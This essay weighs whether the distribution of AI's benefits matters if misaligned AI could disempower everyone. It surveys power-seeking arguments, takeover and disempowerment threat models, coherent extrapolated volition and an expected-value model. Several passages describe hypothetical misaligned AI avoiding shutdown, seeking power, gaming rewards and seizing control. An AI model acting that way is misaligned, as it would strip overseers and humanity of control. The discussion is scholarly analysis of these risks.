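# Does it matter who benefits from AI if misaligned AI could disempower everyone?

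## What the two questions are and why they are set against each other

People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) tend to focus either on whether AI systems will become more capable than people and escape human control, or on who gains from the technology and who has power over it. Some in the first group make the mootness argument, which holds that the second question doesn't matter because an AI that escaped control would kill or disempower everyone, including those who had stood to gain from it. Critics reply that the people who control AI development help determine whether AI escapes, and that an AI that perfectly obeyed a small group could still be a disaster for everyone else.

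The dispute has become practical because companies are trying to build superintelligent AI. According to the preamble of the Statement on Superintelligence, an October 2025 open letter quoted in BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*, many leading AI companies have the stated goal of building, within the coming decade, systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Existing systems already do skilled work in bulk. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), a study of how AI researchers treat one another's concerns, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, chosen partly for its low price, to classify more than 3,500 research papers, nearly all of them from the full text.

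### Three meanings of "who benefits"

The question of who benefits from AI combines at least three questions. The first is who receives the gains, such as profits, cheaper goods and better medicine. The second is whom the systems obey, which might be the user, the company that trained them, a government or some wider public, and these will sometimes want opposite things. The third is who decides how the systems get built, or whether they get built at all.

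People can share in AI's benefits without sharing control over it. A firm could give most of its profits to the public and still make every decision about its next model alone. People can use a free chatbot without having any say in how its makers train it. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) found a similar confusion in calls to "democratise" AI, which might refer to its use, development, profits or governance. The paper notes that these aims sometimes conflict, and it gives governance the main role in settling the trade-offs. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), a paper on how collective decision-making could work for AI, makes a distinction closer to the one needed here, treating development, alignment and governance as three separate things that a democratic process might influence or control.

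Distribution is the division of AI's gains, losses and risks among people, firms and countries. Control of development is the power to decide whether, how fast and with what precautions anyone builds advanced AI, and whom it obeys. The difference matters for the mootness argument because most of the gains arrive only if things go well, but somebody has to decide how to build the system before anyone knows whether they will.

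### Alignment, and why its failure might be dangerous

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) roughly describes the alignment problem as making sure artificial agents "want what we want them to want". An AI system is aligned when it tries to do what its designers or users want, which leaves open who counts as "we" and whether what they want is good. For example, an assistant that faithfully helps an embezzler is aligned with the embezzler. Misaligned AI pursues goals its designers did not intend. This can happen because they rewarded a poor stand-in for what they cared about, or because a goal that worked in training went wrong in a new setting. In one well-known case, an agent learned to open chests with keys, but in a setting with plenty of keys, it collected the keys and ignored the chests.

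Some people define misalignment by what designers intended, but others don't. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) sets out several rival definitions, including one from Richard Ngo and Adam Bales that counts goals as misaligned if they are undesirable from a human perspective. An AI that did exactly what a dictator intended would be aligned by the designers' standard, but most people would judge it badly misaligned by Ngo and Bales's. So someone who says that alignment has to come first may have already included the question of whose wishes count, or may have left it out completely, depending on which definition they use.

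Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task. Many researchers expect a misaligned superintelligence to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. A machine with the goal of fetching coffee cannot fetch it once somebody has switched it off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even if survival is not itself one of its goals. Money, information and computing capacity are also useful for a very wide range of ends, and researchers call all such useful means convergent instrumental goals. Tarsney lays out the further steps to catastrophe. High intelligence does not guarantee any particular aims, so a very intelligent system need not value human welfare. Developers would find it hard to be confident, before release, that training had removed an unwanted tendency. A system with superhuman abilities might well get the power it sought.

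Thorstad objects that the usefulness of power does not show that agents would pursue it to catastrophic lengths. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The argument works only if agents care so little about the consequences that they would accept permanently disempowering humanity to get what they want. Some misaligned systems would not be dangerous, such as one that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea.

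The logical point seems right insofar as the step from "useful" to "worth pursuing whatever the consequences" needs its own argument. Thorstad's evidence that real systems would not take that step is weaker. He asked GPT-4o, now an old model, whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for sensible reasons. A model's reply to a direct question about mass murder is weak evidence of what a far more capable agent would do in the middle of a long task. Tarsney defends part of the power-seeking claim and is unsure about the rest of the case. He concludes that the claim often predicts little, because we frequently cannot tell which of an agent's options brings more power without knowing its goals. But he thinks it predicts more for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which are the ones people fear.

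### What people stand to lose

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or any other permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have achieved. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, report that few scholars of the subject restrict the term to extinction. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, propose using it mainly for extinction, because that is what most people arguing about AI have in mind. The choice matters here because everyone loses if humanity goes extinct, but the broad definition may also cover an irreversible worldwide dictatorship, in which the dictator does not lose.

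Disempowerment is the lasting loss of people's ability to shape their own future, whether or not they die. Adam Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* mentions several ways it could happen. In a human takeover, a group of people might use AI that obeys them to seize power over everyone else. AI might also spread into so many parts of life that people could no longer understand the world well enough to steer it. Or, in an AI takeover, AI systems might seize power for goals of their own. Bales examines this last possibility.

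He begins by distinguishing two sorts of power. One person has "power over" another when they can get the other to do things they would not otherwise do. "Power to" is the capacity to do a broad range of things oneself. "Power over" always involves another person, but that person need not be worse off. For example, a basketball coach who directs a consenting team for the players' own good does not disempower them. A person can also gain "power to" without anyone else losing anything. When a researcher cures cancer, both the researcher and the patients gain wealth and capacity.

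It follows that "AI systems will become powerful" does not by itself mean "people will lose power", although writers on the subject easily move from the first claim to the second. The power to do things helps with almost any goal. To conclude that humans would be disempowered, one has to add, for example, that the systems would take resources people need, or would control people to use their labour or stop them interfering. Bales thinks this becomes much more plausible if some systems have goals that span long periods and large scales, so that more power is always useful. He considers the existing arguments for such goals speculative, and he guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably.

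Bales also separates three kinds of loss. People suffer domination when something holds illegitimate power over them, and incapacitation when they can no longer build a decent life day to day. Disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, and it could happen without the other two. For example, Bales imagines people flourishing on Earth while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy without consulting them. Extinction would also disenfranchise humanity, and a civilisation run by systems indifferent to people has lost one of its safeguards against extinction.

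His definition of disenfranchisement treats humanity as a single party. If a dictator ruled through obedient AI, a human would still shape civilisation, so humanity would count as keeping its influence even though almost everyone alive had lost theirs. That definition is reasonable for a paper about AI takeover, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a human takeover would be any better.

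### AI safety and AI ethics

The novelist Samuel Butler wrote of machine supremacy in 1863, and Alan Turing warned in 1951 that machines would eventually take control. Organised research on AI's dangers came later and developed as two fields. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates their formation to the mid-2010s, when AI systems were coming into practical use.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about superintelligence as a threat to human survival. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned such fears into a technical agenda, covering problems like harmful side effects and systems that game their rewards. AI ethics drew on critical theory and the social study of technology, and its researchers studied bias, privacy and accountability in systems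 already in use. Roytburg and Miller write that safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control and focus on badly specified objectives, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice and ask whose interests the objectives represent.

Concern about who owns AI extends beyond bias in particular products. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues in *Artificial Power* that AI is "fundamentally about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech". On that view, making a firm's systems more reliable leaves the main problem unchanged.

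By November 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just begun working on safety at OpenAI, was joking that the two communities despised each other like the rival Judean liberation fronts in Monty Python. The quarrel became public the next spring. In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. On 30 May, as Goudarzi (2023) reported, more than 350 people signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many critics objected that the signatories included the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna replied that August in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, listing harms already under way: wrongful arrests, widening surveillance, defamation and deepfake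 pornography. The critics said that talk of extinction drew attention away from these harms and suited the companies. Bender was still making this argument in May 2026, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

The distraction charge is nearly the reverse of the mootness argument, and there is little evidence for it. Swoboda and colleagues find nothing to show that talk of existential risk caused the boom in AI investment, and the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, cites a study in which attention to AI ethics seems to have risen after the letters of 2023, and an experiment in which reading about safety concerns made people more supportive of work on ethical ones. He concedes that neither is conclusive. Häggström, who writes from the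 safety side, expected to find each camp telling the other to be quiet, but he found that such calls came overwhelmingly from the ethics camp.

The two fields mostly ignore each other. Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 95.4 per cent of the papers they studied as "disengagement", meaning that the paper neither grapples with the other field's positions nor combines the two fields' concerns. Only 32 papers rejected the other field's framing outright, and ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to do so. A language model scored the papers, and the researchers agreed with it only moderately until they had read its reasons and revised some of their own judgments. This check is weak, but a result this lopsided probably still holds.

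Many people hold both concerns. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said in a single sentence that bias and discrimination are urgent problems and that replacement by smarter machines is a more serious threat. Häggström accuses two prominent critics, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, of cutting the part about urgency when they quoted it. Atoosa Kasirzadeh publishes in both fields. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023) that a purely technical agenda could not deal with either the current or the potential dangers of advanced AI. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) includes an argument for dropping the boundary between the fields, so that preventing any harm from AI, including bias and invasions of privacy, would count as safety work.

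The Statement on Superintelligence has drawn support from well outside both fields. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind it, counted almost 65,000 signatures, including those of Hinton, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The signers want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. The second condition would give the public a say in whether anyone goes ahead, even if scientists agreed that the first had been met.

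## The argument that catastrophe makes distribution moot

Anyone who accepts the mootness argument will think that only the first of those two conditions deserves much attention for now, since public support for a machine that goes on to kill the public is worth nothing. The argument usually turns up as an aside in writing about something else. Set out in full, it goes roughly like this:

1. If anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, it will almost certainly be misaligned.
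2. A misaligned superintelligence would kill or permanently disempower everyone, including its makers, their investors and their governments.
3. People who are dead or permanently disempowered gain nothing from having owned the AI or from having a right to a share of its profits.
4. So if superintelligence goes wrong, it makes no difference how anyone had arranged to divide its benefits.
5. So it makes no difference now how anyone arranges to divide them, and people should work on preventing the catastrophe instead.

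Thorstad and Tarsney's disagreement about power-seeking bears on the first two premises. The third is clearly true of extinction but less clearly true of disempowerment. The people in Bales's example, who flourish on Earth while AI systems settle the galaxy, have lost their say over civilisation but could still be richer or poorer than their neighbours. Apart from such cases, the fourth line follows from the second and third, but the fifth needs further support.

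### Four versions of the argument

People who say something like this may be making any of four claims, and some of these have little to do with distribution.

The mildest version of this argument is that nobody benefits from the catastrophe itself, since misaligned AI would not spare the rich or the country that built it. Katja Grace (2023), in Time's *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, used this point against the claim that a responsible laboratory has to hurry in case a reckless one gets there first. One side can, at least in principle, win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI, so hurrying can be a losing move even for someone entirely selfish. She compares this to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They could all get across by stepping carefully, but one of them wants to sprint because he thinks Bob might, and that he would sprint more carefully than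 Bob.

Many people answered that the companies plainly are racing. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, replies by comparing them to cities hauling wooden horses through their gates, each determined to do it before its enemies do, when nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The cities evidently want the horses, but a city might still be better off without one. She thinks confusing the two does harm, because people use the supposed race to justify putting others at great risk and giving up on persuading rivals to slow down.

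Grace doesn't conclude that distribution is irrelevant. She writes that whether Meta beats Microsoft may not matter much to most people but may matter a great deal to researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune, and that everyone else should be wary of letting them decide. On this account, the danger arises partly because a few people expect large private gains from winning while everyone shares the risk.

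A second claim is that people need to be able to aim AI at something before it makes sense to argue over the target. Nate Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment research groups. His *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022) describes the frontier of the field as the question "can we figure out how to point AGI at anything?" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across the whole range of intellectual work.) His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky took the same view in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), writing that without a technical solution the designers' intentions would be "irrelevant to the outcome". For example, somebody might train an AI to make people smile and find that it covered the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He compared arguing about an AI's goals to planning the party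 after a revolution when there was no prospect yet of even putting up a fight.

The argument is about which problem to solve first, and it leaves the question of who benefits as important as ever. Yudkowsky himself says that a project that solved every technical problem would still be pointless if it had nothing good for the AI to do, and that most successful revolutions fail at that stage. *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards*, a forum post from December 2022, argues that any method that could reliably point AGI at the flourishing of all sapient life could also point it at anything else. So once researchers have the method, some person or group will be making a decision about everyone's future. If nobody has settled beforehand who that should be, it will be whoever has the AGI. The ability to direct AI also comes in degrees. Companies can already train chatbots to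 follow most instructions and refuse others, so they already have to choose whose instructions count, even if the same training would fail on a superintelligence.

The third claim is that effort is scarce and survival should come first. Yudkowsky warned in 2004 that arguing over what AI should want is "easy, fun, and distracting", and that attention drifts to whatever is easiest to argue about. He attributed this to evolution, because minds suited to a tribe of two hundred feel that arguing about politics achieves something. This was probably good advice for the handful of people then working on the problem, but it is harder to apply to everyone. A competition lawyer or a union organiser could not do alignment research anyway, so the hours they spend on who owns AI take very little from it. Public attention and politicians' time are scarcer, but Häggström's thin evidence suggests that concern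 about one kind of harm tends to raise concern about the other. A person can also rank survival first and still think that distribution deserves some work.

The boldest claim is that it makes no difference who builds superintelligence, because everyone would die regardless. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, write that if any company or group builds it with anything remotely like current techniques, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". A page of the book's online supplement, *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, argues that victory by the right side would not prevent this. An AI's preferences "aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest", and current methods do not produce AI that does what its operators intend. According to the page, fixing that would normally take a lot of trial and error, but here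 there is no room for error. It adds that engineers understand AI too poorly to write a safety manual for it, whereas the operators at Chernobyl had a well-understood reactor and careful manuals, which they neglected.

Yudkowsky had given much the same answer in 2004, when people asked what would happen if al-Qaeda wrote an AI. He said it would fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an, which would be the same outcome for everyone living there as filling it with smiley faces. He was more worried about brilliant, well-intentioned university researchers with venture capital, because they were far more likely to build one first.

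Lawfare's review says the book is mainly about what might happen if engineers succeed in building superintelligence. If the book's conditional claim is right, whoever can stop people from building superintelligence holds the most important power. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to agree. The page about good guys blames the failure to stop mainly on world leaders who don't realise the danger, and *March to Stop Superintelligence*, on the book's campaign site, calls for an international treaty to ban the technology. They would invite a country that held out to join on the same terms as everyone else. So they think that control over whether anyone develops superintelligence determines whether people live, and that owning the winning laboratory is worthless.

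### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's 2004 paper is also evidence that people who fear AI takeover can care about fairness. Most of it describes what a superintelligence should do if someone learned to aim one. His proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), is meant to give every living person a say.

Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is actually in box B. Someone who gives him box A does what he asked but doesn't help him. Yudkowsky calls what Fred would choose if he knew better his "volition", and calls working it out "extrapolating" it.

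A superintelligence following CEV would do this for everybody, working out what they would want if they knew more and could think for longer and more clearly. Someone with a complicated plan for getting a banana, for example, might see a simple one after another week's thought. The AI would also work out what people would want if they were more like the people they wished they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred, the AI would not count the killing as part of his volition. Finally, it would work out what people would want if they had "grown up farther together". People form their views in company, so the AI would have to model how they influence one another.

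The AI would then act where all these improved wishes agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later and clearer account, suggests that nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, while still disagreeing about pizza toppings. The AI should therefore prevent the first and not interfere with the second. This differs from a majority vote, because a weak and confused preference among 60 per cent of people might lose to a strong and clear one among 10 per cent. The AI would also need wider agreement to cause a specific outcome than to prevent one. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, it would stop safely or call a programmer.

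The last step allows humanity's extrapolated wishes to replace the whole procedure with something better. This is why Yudkowsky calls CEV an "initial dynamic", the procedure the AI starts from. By the time he finished writing, he had demoted the rules about degrees of agreement because he feared they would make the programmers' first attempt too hard to change.

One of Yudkowsky's stated aims was to give nobody alive a motive to fight over that starting procedure. If a superintelligence would serve whoever programmed it, every faction has a reason to build it first or seize it from those who do, but there is much less to gain from seizing one that would serve everyone equally. In his thought experiment, al-Qaeda's programmers could solve alignment but are afraid of getting the goals wrong, so they ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew in the same position. The American would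 ignore "Implement the Qur'an", but he might agree to distrust his present opinions, work out what he would think if he knew more, and include the whole world. The programmers would have to admit that this was good advice for them too. A similar example on Arbital has two scientists who disagree over the mass of the electron. Neither will let the other program his own figure into an AI, but both can accept a sound method for finding the mass, especially before either knows the answer.

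A plan to remove the motive to fight makes sense only if people act differently before an AI exists depending on whom they expect it to serve. If so, distribution can change the chance of catastrophe, and formal models of AI races try to capture how. The early author most associated with "survival first" had therefore already seen a reason why how control is divided might affect survival.

CEV may not remove the motive. A commenter on Arbital pointed out that equal weight for everyone alive is only one of many possible rules. A rich person could propose weights based on present influence, a traditionalist could include everyone who has ever lived, and someone else could include animals. Equal weights would also drastically cut the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, so they might not keep the peace with the people best placed to break it. The commenter accepts that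 superintelligence might make the world so rich that people who just want happy, normal lives wouldn't mind which rule was used, but many people also care about what happens in the wider world, and their wishes compete for the same resources.

Arbital partly addresses the worry that most of humanity might, on reflection, be selfish enough to keep artificial beings as slaves. It proposes extrapolating the wishes of the project's contributors separately and giving them a yes-or-no vote on the result. This is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's earlier insistence that programmers are "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no bigger vote than anyone else.

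A note added in 2023 describes a worse problem, which Thomas Cederborg found in one proposed way of combining people's wishes. Suppose everyone bargains over the future, and if they fail to agree, a lottery makes one person dictator. Ninety-nine per cent of people, if made dictator, would create a future worth 1 to the others. The remaining 1 per cent sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, which is worth −100 to its victims. The majority's expected result from a failed negotiation is then 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than nothing. They would do better to hand the entire future to the 1 per cent in return for a promise not to build the hell. Yudkowsky agreed that this rules out the lottery as a starting point. In this example humanity survives and its AI works as designed, but a rule for sharing control still makes the future worthless to almost everyone.

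### From "irrelevant if it happens" to "irrelevant now"

The fifth line of the mootness argument does not follow from the fourth. Something that would make no difference in one outcome can still matter a great deal while other outcomes are possible. A patient's pension makes no difference to her if she dies in surgery, but she would be foolish to cancel it beforehand, because she might survive and need it.

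Distribution would be moot if catastrophe were practically certain whatever anyone did. But alignment research would then be as futile as a tax on AI profits, so nobody who recommends working on survival can believe catastrophe is that certain. Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain of disaster only if somebody builds superintelligence with something like present methods, and they say people can still prevent that. If there is a real chance of avoiding catastrophe, it matters what the world would be like afterwards, and how much it matters depends partly on how large that chance is.

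The step would also work if distribution affected neither the probability of catastrophe nor the value of survival. Both conditions are necessary. If a fair division of control made catastrophe even slightly less likely, someone who cared only about survival would have a reason to want it. If a fair division didn't change the risk but made life afterwards much better, it would still be worth having, and rule by a small group might be nearly as bad as rule by AI.

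If misaligned AI disempowered everyone, nobody would keep a share of AI's benefits, however they had been divided. Some people conclude that arguments about distribution should wait until that risk has been dealt with. This is good advice if the differences in dispute are small, too few people are working to prevent the catastrophe, and the benefits can be divided afterwards. It is worse advice if the division will be permanent and could leave some people under others' control. It is bad advice if the dispute also affects who controls AI development. Suppose developers are rewarded for moving fast, and other people will get none of that reward. Those people would like development to slow down, and whether they can make that happen depends on how the dispute over distribution is settled. If they agree to postpone it until the danger has passed, the developers stay in control and keep their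 pace.

The claims about aiming first and about scarce effort hold up better than the others, because they imply only that the question of who benefits should wait. Waiting does little harm if whoever ends up in control later reopens the question. Soares thinks they probably would.

### Whether the people who solve alignment would give up the power

Soares agrees that a small group must not directly decide how the future goes. He would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration to manage the arrival of AGI, but he doesn't expect one, and he has a low opinion of committees. He therefore thinks a few people will have to carry out a "pivotal act", an intervention drastic enough to end the danger that somebody destroys the world with AGI. He wants them to then hand the larger questions to some process that leaves room for moral progress, and to show why that room matters, he asks readers to imagine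 that the Romans had locked in their morals 2,000 years ago.

He is fairly confident that this would happen if anyone got that far. Once the emergency was over, there would be time to study the options. Most people would do badly even by their own standards if they locked in their present opinions, so they have a selfish reason to leave matters open. Anyone who solved alignment would have to be very competent and sane, and he believes that people able to save the world also tend to be willing to give up the power it brings them. All the serious alignment researchers he knows of are trying to avoid leaving their own mark on the future. They often say that if they do the job correctly, "it shouldn't matter who does the job", because a good process should lead to much the same outcome from any decent starting point.

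That last remark sets a standard for the job without predicting who will get the job or whether they will meet the standard. The prediction comes from the argument about competence, which works only if alignment is very hard. If only exceptionally careful people could solve it, a solution would be some evidence that the people who found it were careful. But Soares thinks that in that case, by far the most likely result is that nobody solves it and everyone dies. Humanity is more likely to survive, and so to need the reassurance, if alignment is easier than he expects or if AI systems end up doing most of the research. The reassurance is weakest in those cases because careless or power-hungry people could succeed as well.

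It also concerns the wrong people. The researchers who solve alignment may work for a company with shareholders, in a country whose government can take what they have made, and their moral humility does not bind the company or the government. People's intentions about power they don't have also show little about what they would do with it. Soares replies to cynics that their theory would not have predicted such high-minded researchers. Perhaps it wouldn't, but someone who wanted the power would have every reason to talk the same way. Yudkowsky's thought experiment has a similar gap, because he assumes that his terrorists are terrified of making a moral mistake and sets aside projects run by people who just want to own the world. He also admits that he doesn't know whether the careful projects that remain would have anything to fight over.

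One commenter on the forum LessWrong raised a different objection to the post, calling it "literally false" that all human values lead to a single place on reflection. Moral theories agree about familiar cases but diverge on others, and no way of extending them beyond the familiar cases is neutral. Somebody has to choose a procedure for letting values develop, and the choice will reflect who made it. The commenter didn't find this alarming and only wanted Soares to admit it. Yudkowsky had in effect done so in 2004, when he wrote that the decision to hand decisions to humanity "is still a decision" and that the programmers' choices would make huge differences.

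A defender of the post answered that people converge on what matters most, such as whether slavery is wrong, and can live differently where they disagree on matters of taste, such as ice cream. The defender added that human brains are very similar and that the universe has enough room to satisfy most conflicting wishes. This hope is reasonable, but people came to agree about slavery over centuries of argument in which nobody held decisive power over everyone else, so their agreement is poor evidence of where a procedure chosen by one small group would lead. Soares guesses that it would make little or no difference whether an AI extrapolated his own wishes or all of humanity's. If he is right, who builds an aligned AI hardly matters as long as they use such a procedure.

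On the Effective Altruism Forum, where the same post appeared, another commenter objected to any plan for a small group to act, because nobody yet knew whether a worldwide collaboration was feasible. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied that there might be only one to five years between AI that matches top scientists and AI that far surpasses them, and that most hopes for governance seemed to need closer to fifty. The commenter thought fifty years too pessimistic and pointed to arms control. Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in 1968, and states signed it in 1972. The New START treaty on nuclear weapons took about two years. But the commenter also said that the ideas behind the nuclear agreements of 1972 dated from around 1960, so these precedents fit a five-year window only if governments have done much of the thinking before it opens.

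Soares wrote in 2022 that putting all the relevant research under one global project was unattainable, though more modest coordination might well succeed. The campaign for his 2025 book calls for a worldwide ban, which would require extensive agreement between governments. They would also have to settle who could lift the ban and on what grounds, so they would be bargaining over control of development well before anyone knew how to direct AGI toward any goal.

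## How much weight distribution deserves at a given risk of catastrophe

People who agree that distribution could matter may still disagree about how much, and often this is because they disagree about how likely catastrophe is. A short calculation makes the connection exact. Let p be the probability that misaligned AI kills or permanently disempowers everyone. Let q be the value of the future if that doesn't happen, on a scale where the catastrophe counts as 0 and the best achievable future counts as 1. The expected value of the future is then

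V = (1 − p)q

Lowering p by one percentage point adds 0.01 × q to V, while raising q by one point adds 0.01 × (1 − p). Suppose q is 0.4, meaning that if people survive, the expected future is 40 per cent as good as the best one.

| Chance of catastrophe (p) | Expected value (V) | Gain from one point off p | Gain from one point on q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
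| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

Lowering p by a point is worth the same in every row because its value depends only on q, which doesn't change. Raising q by a point is worth less as catastrophe becomes more likely, because it only helps if catastrophe is avoided. The two gains are equal when p is 0.6. More generally, raising q by a point is worth more than lowering p by a point whenever the chance of survival is higher than q.

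Lowering p by a point may take a very different amount of effort from raising q by a point. If p is 0.5, and the money that would raise q by one point could instead lower p by two, it should go towards lowering p, which adds 0.008 rather than 0.005. Nobody has good estimates of what either change would cost, so the table isn't enough to decide what anyone should work on. But it does show that q can deserve a lot of attention even when the risk of catastrophe is 0.5.

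Distribution could change both numbers at once. Let d measure how widely people share AI's gains and the control of its development. Then

dV/dd = (1 − p)(dq/dd) − q(dp/dd)

The first term is the improvement in the surviving future, weighted by the chance that people survive to see it. The second is the effect on the risk, with a minus sign because a higher p lowers V. Suppose p is 0.5, q is 0.4, and a reform that spreads control more widely adds two percentage points to q and takes one off p. V rises by 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.014. If the reform still added two points to q but made it harder to agree on precautions, and so added three points to p, V would change by 0.010 − 0.012 = −0.002. The reform would then be a mistake, even though it improved the surviving future.

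The mootness argument works only if both terms are close to zero or happen to cancel out. People who make the argument usually rely on a high p, which shrinks the first term but not the second. At p = 0.9, the reform that helps on both counts adds 0.002 through q and still adds 0.004 through p. A pessimist therefore has less reason to care how people would share a good future, but just as much reason to care whether the current distribution of power affects the chance of getting one. The second term disappears only if the prospect of private gain doesn't change how developers race and the risk doesn't depend on who decides how much of it to take. Unless p is very high, the first term disappears only if the surviving world would be about equally good no matter whom its AI obeyed.

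A dictatorship enforced by obedient AI lowers q, because p covers only misaligned AI. Under the broad definition of existential catastrophe, the dictatorship would count under p instead. Either definition is fine if used consistently, but someone who counts dictatorship as a catastrophe can't then say that distribution is irrelevant to preventing catastrophe.

### Bostrom's rule

The best-known case for concentrating on p comes from Bostrom. In "Astronomical Waste", he argued that people who want as much total welfare as possible, whenever it occurs, should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". He later proposed Maxipok, a rule of thumb that anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

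This differs slightly from the mootness argument. Bostrom uses the broad definition, so his followers would still want to prevent a permanent worldwide tyranny. But they would ignore differences between outcomes that count as OK, including most differences in who owns what.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues against the Maxipok rule. In its main example, terrorists may soon be able to kill everyone with biological weapons, and governments could reduce that risk from 1 per cent to zero by forming a strong world government. But that government would permanently increase authoritarian control and make all of future civilisation 5 per cent less valuable. If q is the value of a future in which humanity survives without the world government, the expected value is 0.99q without the government and 0.95q with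 it. Following Maxipok would still mean forming the government, because doing so removes the risk of extinction.

The example depends on the risk being small. At 10 per cent, the comparison would be 0.90q against 0.95q, and Maxipok would give the right answer. At 5 per cent, the two options are equally good. Many people who worry about AI put the risk well above that, so they could reasonably accept a modest loss in quality in exchange for safety. They would still need to estimate that loss first, and Maxipok gives them no reason to do so.

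Maxipok would be almost exactly right if every likely future were either nearly worthless or nearly the best possible, an assumption Forethought calls Dichotomy. One reason to believe it is Bostrom's suggestion that many reasonably good civilisations might approach the best path over time. Soares similarly hopes that decent people would end up in much the same place. If they are right, it hardly matters who starts out with the power.

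One argument for convergence uses a simple model of what people want. Suppose a person's satisfaction is U = f(x) + g(y), where x is what they spend on themselves and y is what they spend on doing good. The function f flattens as x grows, but g rises in proportion to y. Someone rich enough gets almost no satisfaction from another mansion, so nearly all their further spending goes to good causes, even if they care about those causes only slightly. If advanced technology makes everyone enormously rich, most of the world's wealth would go to good causes whoever owned it.

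Forethought makes several objections to this. Some selfish wishes may never be fully satisfied, such as the wish to live as long as possible. One person's wish to be the richest in the world can be satisfied, but if many people have it, they can compete without limit. People may also be wrong about what is good and spend their fortunes building ever more temples to a favourite god, for example. An immortal dictator might discover what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing moral arguments in case they changed his mind. The dictator seems to be the worst problem for the model, because a few selfish people don't matter much when wealth has many owners, but if one person owns everything, that person may be selfish.

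Other defences of Dichotomy don't need people to converge. One is that there might be a limit to how good a future can be, so that any decent future comes close to it. Forethought replies that badness seems to have no such limit, so futures could still differ greatly in how bad they are. Another defence is that the best use of resources might be a thousand times better than almost any other, so that any future that doesn't make the best use of them is comparatively worthless. Forethought is agnostic about this, but points out that different groups might settle different parts of space and run them by different values. The value of the future would then depend directly on distribution, and could be anything from nothing to the maximum, depending on what share of the resources went to groups who used them well. If thousands of groups shared the resources, though, their good and bad choices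 would tend to average out, and it would be harder for anyone today to change the total.

Bostrom offered Maxipok only as a rule of thumb, so a few counterexamples don't refute it. It also has a practical advantage, because rival governments can much more easily agree that they don't want everyone to die than agree on what a good future would be. Some of Forethought's proposals avoid this difficulty by putting decisions off, such as a temporary ban on claiming resources in space and clauses that require governments to reauthorise major treaties. Others still face it, such as advocating for institutions in which no single country or company dominates AGI, which means asking the likely winners to give something up.

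### The case for better futures

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, makes the positive case for q in "Better Futures" (2025), an essay series partly written with Fin Moorhouse. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* explains that the series uses the same two-factor model, calling 1 − p "Surviving" and q "Flourishing". MacAskill illustrates it with an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century and a future only 10 per cent as good as it could be. On those figures, adding one percentage point to Flourishing is worth eight times as much as adding one to Surviving.

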